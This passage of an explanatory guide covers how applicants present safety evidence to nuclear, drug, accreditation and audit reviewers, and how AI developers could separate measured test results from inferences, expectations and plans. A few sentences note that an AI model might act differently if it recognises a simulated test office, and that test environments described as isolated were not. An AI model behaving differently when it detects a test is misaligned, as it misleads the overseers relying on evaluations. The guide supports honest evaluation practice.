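# Presenting safety evidence to regulators: stating gaps and separating what was measured from what was intended

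## What regulators and accreditors ask for

A safety submission is the set of documents an organisation gives to an outside body when it needs that body's permission or recognition. Reactor operators, drug companies, military equipment projects, universities and testing laboratories all write them, and AI developers have begun to write something similar. The applicant is the organisation that submits the evidence and asks for a decision, and the reviewer is the regulator, accreditor or independent assessor who judges the submission.

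Safety evidence is almost never complete. An operator who asks to build a reactor has no operating record for it, and a drug trial is usually too small to catch the rarest side effects. Applicants fill the gaps with calculations, forecasts and plans, and much of the skill in writing a submission is in helping the reviewer distinguish these from observed facts. Reviewers accept more missing evidence for some decisions than for others, and the amount varies considerably between fields.

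### Who decides, and who has to prove it

A regulator is a public authority with legal power to allow or forbid an activity. For example, a drug regulator decides whether a company may sell a new medicine, and a nuclear regulator decides whether an operator may build, start or modify a reactor.

An accreditor judges whether organisations meet a published standard and certifies those that do. It can rarely shut an organisation down, but losing accreditation may be just as serious. The Southern Association of Colleges and Schools Commission on Colleges (SACSCOC) accredits degree-granting colleges in the southern United States. According to its *Resource Manual for The Principles of Accreditation* (2024), SACSCOC also acts as a gatekeeper for federal student-aid programmes, so a college that loses its accreditation could lose much of its income.

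In both settings the applicant has to make the case. For hearings before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, one sentence settles the matter. Under the NRC's *Burden of proof*, the applicant, or whoever proposes an order, carries the burden unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. (That is the wording as the NRC posted it in November 2025. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* describes new hearing procedures for proceedings noticed on or after 3 December 2026, so anyone in a later case should check the current text.)

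American drug rules put the burden of proof on the applicant, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse a marketing application because of gaps in the evidence, without proving that the drug is harmful. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lists tests showing that the drug is unsafe as one ground for refusal. The agency may also refuse because the applicant left out tests that it could reasonably have run, because the results fail to show that the drug is safe, or because there is too little information to tell.

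There are good reasons to make the applicant prove safety. The applicant designed the product, holds the data and stands to profit, while other people will suffer most of the harm if the approval is a mistake. And if the reviewer had to prove danger, the least-tested product would be the easiest to get approved.

In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial reactor licences rely on an earlier authorisation of the design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, instead of producing the same evidence again. Applicants must still show how the earlier authorisation satisfies NRC regulations, and must address any change in the design, its functions, its hazards, its site or the safety assumptions behind it. Opponents argued that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule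 allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC replied that it would continue to review applications independently, and it added a subsection to confirm that safety standards stay the same.

Approval also does not end a project team's responsibility for safety. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety manual, states that following an adviser or complying with a regulator is evidence of good practice, but that project teams keep their safety responsibilities.

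### Rules to meet and goals to reach

A prescriptive regime lists what the applicant must do or have. SACSCOC, for instance, requires a governing board of at least five members. To show compliance, the applicant need only cite the requirement and name the board's members. A reviewer can spot a gap because a requirement on the list has no evidence beside it.

A goal-based regime sets the required outcome and leaves the method to the applicant. UK nuclear regulation works largely this way. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for its inspectors, prescribes no format and leaves the level of detail to the operator. The operator must therefore explain things that a rulebook would have settled, such as how it searched for hazards, which protective measures it considered and why it chose the ones it did. Gaps are harder to see under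 this kind of regime, because a safety case can look complete even when it omits a hazard the applicant never thought of.

Few regimes are purely one or the other. Even the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a design to follow recognised codes and standards, and the operator to identify and justify each departure. ASEMS states that defence projects face some legal requirements that are absolute and others that are for tolerable risk, so a submission has to address both.

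The United States is moving towards goal-based nuclear rules. In mid-2026 the NRC proposed a broad set of changes that it called more flexible, risk-informed and performance-based, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that existing regulations had not kept pace with new technologies. He has a point, since a rule written for one type of reactor may make little sense for another. But reviewing against goals also takes more judgement. Under one of the NRC's newer licensing frameworks, an applicant demonstrates its safety features through a combination of analyses, test programmes, prototype testing and operating experience, and the reviewer has to judge whether the combination is good enough. FedScoop also reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell warned Congress that the agency has been losing its most experienced staff, which probably harms reviews that depend on judgement more than those that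 follow a checklist.

### Four kinds of submission

A safety case sets out the reasoning and the evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. British nuclear site licences require one for any operation that may affect safety. The case is usually a hierarchy of documents, with a summary at the top and test results, reliability data and design details at the bottom. A fault schedule, in the middle of the hierarchy, lists the events that could start an accident, how often the operator expects each one, what would happen without protection, and which equipment or human actions provide it. The case also sets the limits within which staff must run the plant.

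Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation assess the safety case, normally to inform a decision on whether to permit a particular stage, such as construction, commissioning or operation. They expect mostly statements of future intent, claims and principles at the concept stage, and far more detail, evidence and analysis by the time of operation.

Defence projects separate the full body of evidence from a safety case report that summarises it at a milestone. Under the ASEMS procedure, a project safety committee reviews the report, together with an independent safety auditor if the project has appointed one, and agrees it if it fairly represents the current state of safety. A person with formally delegated responsibility then authorises it and accepts the risk. Outside regulators may also have to approve it. A project can go ahead with "caveats", which limit use while some information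 is missing, provided someone has worked out how users will learn of the limits and who will enforce them. The report may also conclude that the system is not safe enough, which is a valid outcome under the manual.

A company applying to market a drug submits clinical trials, laboratory and animal studies, information about manufacturing quality and, often, data on patients' experience of the disease and its treatment. It also proposes the drug's labelling. FDA specialists review the evidence and, as the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains, decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks when people use the drug as the label directs.

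The agency can approve a drug with conditions. It may limit approval to patients in whom the benefits clearly exceed the risks, require a prominent warning, impose a risk-management programme or order further studies after the drug goes on sale.

A college judges its own compliance with each standard and explains its reasoning in a self-study, which the accreditor SACSCOC calls a Compliance Certification. Committees drawn from other institutions review it, some of them on site, and SACSCOC's Board of Trustees decides whether to grant or reaffirm accreditation, impose a sanction, or refuse or remove membership. If the board finds that a member fails a core requirement, one of the basic standards, it must impose a sanction.

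SACSCOC tells colleges that asserting compliance is not enough. It distinguishes documents that describe how a college operates (bylaws, handbooks, policies) from documents that show how it operates in practice (minutes, completed audits, student complaints), and it usually wants both. For example, a grievance policy shows that the college has a procedure, while the file of an actual grievance shows that somebody followed it. If a college has never needed to use a policy, it should explain that this is why it has no example.

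An accredited laboratory tests an item sent in by a customer, such as a steel sample, using a stated method, and reports the results. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires the report to identify the item, the method and the dates of the tests, to give the results with their units and, where relevant, their uncertainty, and to record any departure from the method. The report also states that the results relate only to the items tested.

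The accreditation body reviews whether the laboratory is competent to do this kind of work, but it does not approve individual reports. The customer, or a regulator later in the process, decides whether the steel is fit for a pressure vessel. A good test report may therefore supply a fact for someone else's safety case without claiming that anything is safe.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement the applicant wants to show is true. The evidence consists of the facts that support it. The argument is the reasoning that links the two, and is the part applicants most easily forget to write down.

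The Office for Nuclear Regulation gives the example of a claim that nuclear fuel stays intact, and so keeps its radioactive fission products inside, during normal operation and anticipated faults. Suppose the evidence is a set of tests in which sample fuel rods stayed sealed at a certain temperature. To establish the claim, the operator also has to argue that the samples match the fuel in the reactor, that the reactor's fuel will stay below the tested temperature in every anticipated fault, and that heat is the main thing likely to break it. Each of these arguments could be wrong even if the laboratory did its work perfectly, which is one reason inspectors usually expect several kinds of evidence for an important claim, such as calculations and operating records as well as tests.

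### How much is enough

Two standards show how differently regulators can answer this question.

Since 1962, American law has required "substantial evidence" before a company may market a drug as effective. The statute, as quoted in OpenJurist's *Pfizer Inc v. L Richardson*, defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, by experts with suitable training and experience. A controlled study compares the drug's effect with the outcome under another condition, such as a placebo or an existing treatment. A doctor's belief that the drug works is not enough, nor is a plausible explanation of why it should. The US Supreme Court confirmed in 1973, in an opinion that FindLaw reproduces, that the FDA must refuse approval if substantial evidence is lacking and withdraw any approval already given.

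That test covers only effectiveness. Every drug can do harm, so for safety the FDA weighs risks against benefits, and the balance depends on the disease. It may accept a serious side effect in a drug for a grave illness with no other treatment, and reject the same side effect in a preventive medicine for healthy people. The agency also accepts some uncertainty when it decides, for instance about rare adverse events or whether the drug keeps working over many years.

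The second standard comes from British safety law, which obliges employers to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The applicant has to record the options it considered for preventing or reducing a risk. It may reject one because another works better, or because the cost, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose an extra filter costs £1 million and would prevent harm valued at £800,000. The filter would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator would struggle to justify rejecting it under ALARP, because the cost exceeds the benefit by only a quarter.

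The Office for Nuclear Regulation uses numerical targets to help its inspectors judge whether risks are low enough, but it first looks at whether the operator has followed regulations, standards and other good practice. It also asks operators to list considerations such as government policy separately from the argument that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Inspectors can then see whether the risk meets that test or whether the operator is asking for permission on other grounds.

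The two standards reveal different failings. A drug that works may still fail because it has no controlled trial, and a reactor operator may fall short despite flawless test data because it never considered a cheap extra safeguard.

### The duty to be complete and accurate

These standards work only if reviewers can trust the applicant's documents. Reviewers see what the applicant chooses to send and can repeat only a small part of the work, so most regimes also impose a general duty of accuracy.

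The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), section 50.9 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires information from an applicant or licence holder to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". "Material" means, roughly, capable of affecting the regulator's decision, so an accurate document can break the rule by leaving out something material. The applicant must also notify the Commission within two working days of identifying information with a significant implication for public health and safety, unless another reporting rule already covers it.

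There is a catch in this second duty. An applicant violates it only by keeping quiet about information that it has itself identified as significant, so a company that never recognises a problem does not breach that paragraph. The general duty still applies to whatever it submitted. (The NRC is revising its regulations wholesale under an executive order of May 2025, and applicants should note the date of any text they cite. The matching rule for nuclear materials, in the eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information*, kept the same general duty in a copy from July 2026.)

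As a condition of membership, a SACSCOC college agrees to make complete, accurate and honest disclosure and to provide all pertinent information, "whether complimentary or otherwise", including reports by other accreditors, licensing agencies and auditors. Its chief executive and its accreditation liaison must check the accuracy of what it submits. The college does not have to argue in its Compliance Certification that it has integrity, but SACSCOC will impose a sanction or take other adverse action if it finds that the college lacks it.

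### Why AI is harder

All of these regimes depend on the applicant being able to say what the product is for. A safety case covers a given use in a given setting, and a drug approval covers the conditions on the label. The developer of a general-purpose AI model cannot list all of its uses in advance. One customer may use the model to write software, another may use it to answer medical questions, and a third may give it access to email and let it act unsupervised. Testing the model in one use provides little evidence about the others.

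Developers also change their models often. Further training, a new safety filter, different standing instructions or access to another tool can each alter what a model does, and a test result applies to the version tested. Nuclear applicants face a similar problem when they rely on evidence from an earlier design, and the NRC makes them account for each difference. But a reactor design may stay fixed for years, while an AI developer may make several changes between the main tests and the release, and more in the following month.

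AI has no agreed pass mark for safety, although some laws now require developers to file safety documents and some developers have borrowed the safety-case format. By contrast, American drug law has had its "substantial evidence" test since 1962 and British employers have worked under the "reasonably practicable" duty since 1974, and decades of cases and guidance have clarified what those terms mean. If an AI model gives dangerous instructions in 3 out of 1,000 attempts, a reviewer has no settled rule for deciding whether that is acceptable. Where a threshold exists, the developer has often chosen it, so the submission has to justify the threshold as well as report the result.

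## Sorting statements into measured, inferred, expected and intended

A reviewer who wants to compare a test result with a threshold first has to find the result. Drafts often bury it in a sentence with a forecast and a policy, all in the same confident present tense. An AI developer might write this about the filter that screens requests to its model:

> The filter blocks harmful requests, so users cannot obtain dangerous instructions, and staff review every attempt.

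That sentence may rest on one test, a guess about users and a policy that nobody has carried out yet. The developer probably knows which is which, but the reviewer can't tell and may have no chance to ask. Under SACSCOC's *Handbook for Institutions Seeking Reaffirmation* (2020), the committee that first assesses a college works only from the documents the college has sent, and its members may contact the college only about technical trouble opening them.

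The developer can avoid the problem by sorting its statements into four types before it writes the submission: measured results, inferences, expectations and intentions.

### Splitting the draft

The first step is to split the draft into single statements, each of which could be true while the others are false. The splits usually come at "and", "so", "because" or "which means". The sentence about the filter contains three statements, and the word "every" in the last one probably needs a separate check.

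SACSCOC teaches colleges to read its standards this way. One standard requires that the governing board "selects and regularly evaluates" the chief executive. The handbook breaks this into four parts: the governing board itself must act, it must select the chief executive, it must evaluate the chief executive, and the evaluations must be regular. A college whose board selected its president but has evaluated her only once, nine years ago, meets the first three parts but fails the standard because the evaluations aren't regular. Many findings of non-compliance at the first review occur because a college addressed most parts of a standard but missed one.

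A long submission may contain thousands of statements, but the only ones worth sorting are those that could change the reviewer's decision if they were false.

### What record shows that this happened?

The author should ask this question of every statement on the list. A record is something made at the time, or soon afterwards, that another person can read, such as a test log, meeting minutes or a completed audit.

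A measured result is something observed and recorded on an identified version of the system under stated conditions. A statement counts as one if a record shows exactly what the statement asserts. If minutes show that the board approved an incident policy on 3 March, for example, the approval is a measured result, but the minutes don't show that anyone has followed the policy.

An inference is a conclusion drawn from measured results and a stated assumption. Suppose the filter blocked most harmful requests in a test, and the developer concludes that it would block most harmful requests from the public. This assumes that the test requests resemble the public's, and the developer must state and defend that assumption. SACSCOC requires something similar of a college that submits assessment results for only a sample of its degree programmes. The sample must cover every school and level, and the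 college must make a compelling case that it represents the rest. The college must also hold the data for the programmes it left out, because the committee may ask to see them.

An expectation is a prediction about behaviour that nobody has observed, and an intention is a design aim, policy or plan, whether or not anyone has carried it out.

The line between inferences and expectations is the least clear, because extrapolating from a test to real use is also a kind of prediction. As a working rule, a statement is an inference if the author can name the measured results behind it and explain how it follows from them. Otherwise it is an expectation. When two people label the same statement differently, it usually needs to be split further. "The filter is effective" could take any of the four labels, which is a good reason to leave it out.

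### Making the wording match

The verb in a statement should match its label. For a measured result, the developer writes that the filter "blocked 412 of 430 requests". If blocking such requests is only intended, the developer writes that the filter "is designed to block" them, and if it is expected, that the filter "should block" them. An inference should include its basis in the same sentence, as in "judging by this test, the filter would block most similar requests from users".

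Statements in the plain present tense, such as "the filter blocks harmful requests", are best avoided because they cover every request, past and future, and no test could support a claim that broad.

SACSCOC tells colleges to use the past tense for actions they have taken and the present for current policies and procedures. The future tense signals something not yet done, so it normally appears only in the action plans for standards that a college admits it does not fully meet. This is good advice, but the present tense can still be ambiguous. "The board evaluates the president each year" could describe a rule in the bylaws or what the board actually does. Someone writing a safety submission should specify which, as in "the bylaws require the board to evaluate the president each year" or "the board evaluated the president in each of the past five years".

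"Should" and "will" are also ambiguous. "Staff should report incidents within a day" may be a forecast or an order, which counts as an intention. "The developer expects staff to report incidents within a day" is clumsier but can only be a forecast.

### The evidence register

An evidence register is a table that lists each claim with its type, its source, the version tested and its limits.

The statement column holds the submission's exact wording so that a reviewer can search for it. The type column holds one of the four labels. If a statement seems to need two labels, the author should split it.

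The source column identifies a record precisely enough for someone unfamiliar with the work to find it, so "internal testing" is too vague. For an inference, the source is the row it is based on and the document that explains the reasoning. For an expectation, it is the person who made the prediction and their reasons, and for an intention, it is the policy or plan that states it.

The version column needs more care for AI than for most products. It should identify the model, the filter, the standing instructions and the tools. If nobody has tested the statement on any version, the entry is "none".

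The limits column, which takes the longest to fill in honestly, records the conditions outside which the statement may fail. SACSCOC expects a college's evidence to be current and to represent more than an isolated case, and checking safety evidence against both criteria can help identify its limits.

Here are four rows for the filter, with invented details:

| No. | Statement | Type | Source | Version tested | Limits |
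|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The filter blocked 412 of 430 harmful requests on 4 May. | Measured result | Test log 14, with all requests and outcomes | Model 2.1, filter 7, no tools | Staff wrote the requests, all in English and each a single message. |
| 2 | Judging by row 1, the filter would block most similar requests from users. | Inference | Row 1; memo 3, which compares the test requests with a sample of users' requests | Model 2.1, filter 7, no tools | The memo compares topic and length only. Users may disguise requests better than staff did. |
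| 3 | The filter should also block harmful requests in Portuguese. | Expectation | Filter team's note of 9 May, based on experience with an older filter | None | Nobody has tested this filter in Portuguese. |
| 4 | The developer plans for staff to review each blocked request within a day. | Intention | Review policy, which managers approved on 12 May | None | The review team starts work in June and has reviewed nothing yet. |

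Row 2 depends on row 1, so a mistake in the test log would affect both. When the review team starts work, the developer should keep row 4 and add a fifth row recording what happened, perhaps "staff reviewed 61 of 64 blocked requests within a day in June". Overwriting row 4 would hide any difference between what was planned and what was done.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation warns that detailed diagrams of claims and evidence can create an illusion of rigour if nobody challenges them or compares them with reality. A neat register could easily do the same. One easy check is to have someone who didn't write the draft try to open the source of every measured result.

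### Where three fields draw the line

SACSCOC distinguishes documents that describe how a college operates from documents that show it operating, which amounts to separating intentions from measured results. The distinction matters most for policies. Where a standard calls for a policy, SACSCOC expects the college to show that it has written, approved and published the policy, and that it implements and enforces it. A handbook and meeting minutes will show approval and publication. Showing implementation takes records from practice, and a college may have a good reason for having none.

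SACSCOC's *DR CCR Template*, a form for colleges' compliance reports, gives the example of a policy for dismissing board members. Unless the college says it has never had to dismiss one, the reviewer can't tell whether the policy hasn't been needed or has been ignored. An AI developer with an emergency procedure for withdrawing a model may be in the same position. It could run a drill, which would at least measure how the procedure worked in the drill.

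SACSCOC may soon ask colleges for less evidence. (It became The Commission on Colleges and Universities on 1 September 2026, as SACSCOC announced, but the old name is still on its manuals.) SACSCOC's *Principles Review* (2026) presents draft standards that would let a president or board chair sign a statement that the college complies with some standards, with no narrative or supporting documents. The drafting committee had not yet chosen those standards in June, and SACSCOC (2026) expected approval of the new set in December.

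The change would save colleges work, and it seems harmless for SACSCOC's own example, public information, which anyone can look up. But it would be a poor model for safety evidence, because a signature shows that the president vouched for something, and a reviewer would still want to know what the president had relied on.

In nuclear regulation, the acceptable mix of statements changes as a project advances. At the concept stage, when there is no plant to measure, the safety case can consist mostly of intentions. Before construction, the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the operator to have done enough analysis to show that the plant can run safely, and to list any confirmatory work still to do. The operator also normally freezes the design at this point and puts later changes through a formal process.

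Before operation, the safety case has to address the plant as built. Operators test its systems in a phase called commissioning, often first without nuclear material and then with it. These tests should, as far as practicable, show that every system works safely and prove the safety claims made for the equipment. The regulator wants every aspect of nuclear safety to have been demonstrated by the end of commissioning with nuclear material. An operator can carry an unresolved issue from one stage to the next, but with a growing risk that the regulator will not let the project proceed.

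An intention in this system therefore has a deadline. Applicants in other fields could do the same by noting, beside each intention in the register, the decision by which a measured result is due.

The as-built stage exists because plants differ from their drawings. Inspectors still find safety cases that don't match the facility because of changes during construction, later modifications or ageing. Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 servicemen, similarly found that safety cases for older aircraft tended to describe them as designed and ignore their deterioration and maintenance problems. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to the as-built plant is the version customers will use, with its filter, instructions and tools. A result from an earlier version supports at most an inference about the one customers will use.

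Auditors go further and issue separate reports on design and operation. A company that handles other firms' data, such as a payroll or cloud-storage provider, may commission a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines its controls, the rules and mechanisms that protect, for instance, security and privacy. AccountingTools' *The difference between SOC Type 1 and Type 2 reports* explains that a Type 1 report covers the company's description of its system and whether its controls are suitably designed. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also assesses how well the controls operated during a set period. That period is commonly 12 months but can range from six to 18, according to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*. The Journal of Accountancy notes that when a report covers operation, the accountant also describes the tests and their results.

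Suppose a company has a rule that it cancels employees' passwords on the day they leave. A Type 1 report can support the statement that the rule and the mechanism behind it are suitable. Only a Type 2 report can support a statement about whether the company actually cancelled the passwords last year, and even that report doesn't measure what the company will do next year. Wolf & Company, an audit firm, suggests that recipients of a Type 1 report ask why the company chose it and whether a Type 2 will follow. The reason may be innocent, such as a recent merger that changed the controls. An applicant who writes only that a supplier "has a SOC 2 report" leaves out the type and the period, which the reviewer needs.

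These three practices focus on the difference between what an organisation set up and what happened afterwards. They help less with separating a measured result from an inference. Other fields have tools for that. Accredited laboratories keep opinions separate from results in their reports, and the FDA's benefit-risk table has one column for evidence and uncertainties and another for conclusions and reasons.

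### How labels get lost

A statement can start with the right label and lose it as people copy it from one document to another. The Office for Nuclear Regulation lists this as a common problem. For example, someone assumes early in a safety case that two safety systems are far enough apart that a fire won't reach both. Later sections treat the assumption as fact, though nobody has substantiated it.

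Large safety cases consist of many documents, which staff review and approve one at a time. The regulator has found that organisations then assume the whole case is sound because every part has a signature. Someone writing a later document has no particular reason to doubt a statement that has already been approved. Citing the statement's row number in the register, instead of repeating the statement, would at least lead that writer back to the label.

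Summaries that leave out weaknesses in the data do similar damage, because decision-makers may read little else. Nuclear operators use probabilistic safety analysis to estimate how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has seen analyses that look impressive but rest on insufficient or unreliable data, with no clear warning in the safety case, particularly in its summary.

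The same thing could happen to the filter. The test log shows that it blocked 412 of 430 harmful requests, all in English and written by staff. In the main report, this becomes "the filter blocks 96% of harmful requests", with no mention of the language or who wrote the requests. In the summary, it becomes "the filter stops harmful requests", which also leaves out the 18 failures. These details can be lost without anyone lying, but the accurate version is short enough for any summary: "In an English-language test, the filter blocked 412 of 430 harmful requests."

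Another common error is to cite a policy or a design as proof of practice. A disclosure by Anthropic in July 2026 and a report that August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, both concerned AI test environments that people had described as isolated but turned out not to be. "The test environment is isolated" belongs in a register as an intention until someone has checked it and recorded the check.

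### Hard cases

Some evidence seems to fit two labels, usually because a record exists but covers something slightly different from the claim.

Suppose an operator runs a computer simulation of 10,000 reactor faults, and the fuel stays below its temperature limit in all of them. This is a measured result about the simulation. The claim that the real fuel would stay below the limit is an inference, because it assumes that the program represents the reactor well enough. The operator has to support that assumption separately, for instance by comparing the program's predictions with experiments. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects operators to show that their analytical methods are valid for the application, so a program validated for one type of fuel may need further validation for another.

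In a simulated test, a developer might give an AI model a mock office with invented colleagues and a fake email account. The model is real and only its surroundings are simulated, so what it did is a measured result for those conditions. The claim that it would do the same in a real office is an inference. The model might act differently there, especially if it can recognise the mock office.

Expert judgement is harder to classify because the record shows only that the expert gave an opinion, which may rest on a calculation, a habit of their profession or a hunch. If a fire engineer measures the distance between the two safety systems and uses a published method to conclude that a fire would not spread from one to the other, that conclusion is an inference, which another engineer could check. If the engineer looks at a drawing and says the distance seems fine, that is an expectation, however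 senior the engineer. The register should include the expert's name, the information they had and whether anyone challenged them.

The regulator has also noticed that when operators cite expert judgement, it usually supports the claim and requires no further work or spending. The experts are sometimes right, but honest judgement should sometimes find that a claim fails without improvements. A reviewer might therefore ask to see the judgements that went against the applicant, and should give the others less weight if there are none.

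The last case, which is specific to AI, is grading by a model. Developers often have far more test responses than people can read, so they may use a model, perhaps their own, to grade them. Suppose one version of a grader marks 130 of 10,000 responses as harmful. That count is the measured result. The statement that "1.3% of responses were harmful" is an inference, because the grader may have missed harmful responses or marked harmless ones as harmful.

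The developer can estimate how many harmful responses the grader missed by having people read a random sample of the 9,870 it passed. If they read 1,000 and find 12 harmful ones, the grader has probably missed about 118 (1.2% of 9,870). If all 130 marked responses were harmful, the total is about 248, or 2.5% of the 10,000 responses, almost double the figure in the draft. People should also check a sample of the marked responses, since some may be false alarms.

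If the grader is the developer's own model, it may also share blind spots with the model under test when the two had similar training. It could then pass exactly the unsafe responses that the tested model misclassifies as safe. A grader from another company might help, though it could have been trained on much the same material. Human checks are better evidence if the readers know the subject well enough to recognise a dangerous answer. The register needs separate rows for the grader's marks, the human check and the estimate drawn from both, with the grader's version recorded beside the model's.

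## Fixing the test in advance and reporting the result

A result such as "the filter blocked 412 of 430 harmful requests" can be accurate and still mislead. The developer may have run three tests and reported the best one, thrown out 40 awkward requests as unfair, or chosen the pass mark after seeing the score, and the reviewer couldn't tell from the number. The usual remedy is pre-specification. Before anyone sees the data, the developer writes down the question, the outcome it will measure, the analysis and the pass mark, and later reports any departure from that plan.

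### Writing the plan first

Drug companies have worked this way for decades. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common technical rules, has a guideline on trial statistics called E9, which the FDA published as *Guidance on Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998). Under E9, a company writes a protocol before the trial begins, setting out the design and the main features of the analysis. It can write a more detailed statistical plan later, but must finish it before "breaking the blind", when the analysts learn which patients received the drug. The company should formally record when it finished the plan and when the blind was broken.

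Only the analyses in the protocol or its formal amendments count as confirmatory, meaning that they can provide firm evidence for a claim. The company may run others, since data often raise unexpected questions, but its report must keep them separate from the planned ones and explain every departure from the plan. The FDA also expects the report to state when the company made its decisions about method, and refers companies to E3, a companion guideline on the structure of trial reports. For each change, a reviewer will want to know the date, the reason, who decided and what results they had already seen. The last matters most, because people who haven't seen the results can't choose a change to make them look better.

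Regulators are so strict because a company could make a useless drug appear to work by reporting only the comparison that looks significant. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the company makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The company also has to specify in the plan exactly what the trial will estimate, which ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), calls the estimand. "Does the drug relieve pain?" is too vague, because some patients will take an extra painkiller during the trial. The company could use their pain scores regardless, or estimate what the scores would have been without the extra painkiller. Both are reasonable, but they answer different questions, and the company should choose between them before it designs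 the trial. ICH also wants the planned analysis to be detailed enough for an outsider to replicate precisely, followed by a sensitivity analysis to check how much the result depends on the assumptions.

A plan for the filter test might fit on half a page:

- Question: what share of harmful requests, in English and in a single message, gets past filter 7 on model 2.1?
- Outcome: two trained graders, working separately, judge whether the response would help someone cause harm. A third grader settles disagreements.
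- Analysis: the number of harmful responses divided by the number of requests sent. Requests that time out stay in the total, and the developer reports them separately.
- Pass mark: no more than 5.0%, with a stated rule for dealing with uncertainty.

The line about timeouts matters because, if 30 requests time out and the developer can decide afterwards whether to count them as blocked, that decision can move the score by several points.

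The developer should be able to prove when it wrote the plan. It could use a public registry, or send the plan to the reviewer before testing starts. (The test requests themselves may need to stay out of public view, since a model might otherwise learn them in training. A sealed copy would do.)

The main objection to pre-specification is that it can commit a developer to a poor test. If someone publishes a new way of getting round filters the week after the plan is final, the developer should take it into account, either by amending the plan and dating the amendment, or by trying the technique informally and then running a planned test on fresh requests. This adds a round of testing, which seems a small burden for a claim that might decide whether a model goes on sale.

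### The antidepressant trials

In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published evidence on 12 approved antidepressants with the FDA's records. They identified every randomised, placebo-controlled trial in the FDA's files for these drugs, then searched for matching journal articles and contacted the companies. The results of 23 of the 74 trials had never been published, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*.

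Almost all the missing trials were ones that the FDA had not judged positive. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that the 74 trials included 12,564 patients, and that the FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that they found a statistically significant benefit. Journals published all but one of those 38, but did not publish 22 of the other 36. A doctor who read every published article would have seen 51 trials, of which the FDA had judged 37, or 73%, positive, compared with 51% of all 74.

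Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, meaning how much more patients' depression scores changed on the drug than on placebo, divided by the spread of the scores. For all 12 drugs, the effect was smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals, from 10% smaller for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 11% for a slow-release form of paroxetine up to 39% for mirtazapine and 41% for nefazodone.

The two drugs with the smallest reductions, fluoxetine and slow-release paroxetine, had no unpublished trials, so their reductions must have come from how the articles reported the trials. Some articles had reported analyses selectively. Even if every trial had been published, a reader would still have needed to know which analysis the company had planned.

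*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) later updated the analysis by comparing trials of newer antidepressants with trials of the older ones.

The original comparison was possible only because a list of trials existed independently of the published results. An AI developer can give its reviewer a similar list of every safety test it began on the model, including those it abandoned and why it stopped them. Drug companies already have to account for every patient who entered a trial, and the developer would account for every test in the same way.

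### A biology trial that missed its main result

At least one AI study has closely followed the approach used for drugs. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether large language models help beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The worry is that a language model could give a malicious amateur skills that used to take years to acquire.

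The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them harmless materials, a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody taught the participants any techniques.

The team registered the trial publicly before it began. They registered the statistical plan, guided by E9(R1), after the trial started but before the analysts knew which participants had used the models. The trial would be judged on its primary endpoint, which was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

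Four of the 77 participants with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The models may still have made a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

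Hong and colleagues therefore ran a further analysis, pooling all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models would raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They label the estimate post hoc, meaning that they chose the analysis after seeing the results. The estimate also concerns success on one typical task, whereas the primary endpoint required success on three.

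The results for growing cells show how much the choice of participants can matter. Among everyone in the trial, 68.8% of those with models succeeded and 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). A team with no plan could have presented the second comparison as its finding, and perhaps believed it. This team had committed in advance to counting everyone, so it reported the second comparison as a supporting result.

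The researchers also disclosed changes to their plan. They replaced their original significance test because it is unreliable when successes are rare. After the laboratory work had ended, they lowered the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure because they had given participants too little DNA to reach it. They made this second change before they knew who had used the models, and it made the task easier for both groups, so it is less alarming than a change that late would normally be.

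An AI developer might be tempted to cite the trial as showing that language models don't help novices, and a critic might cite the factor of 1.42 alone. A fair summary needs both results and a label for each:

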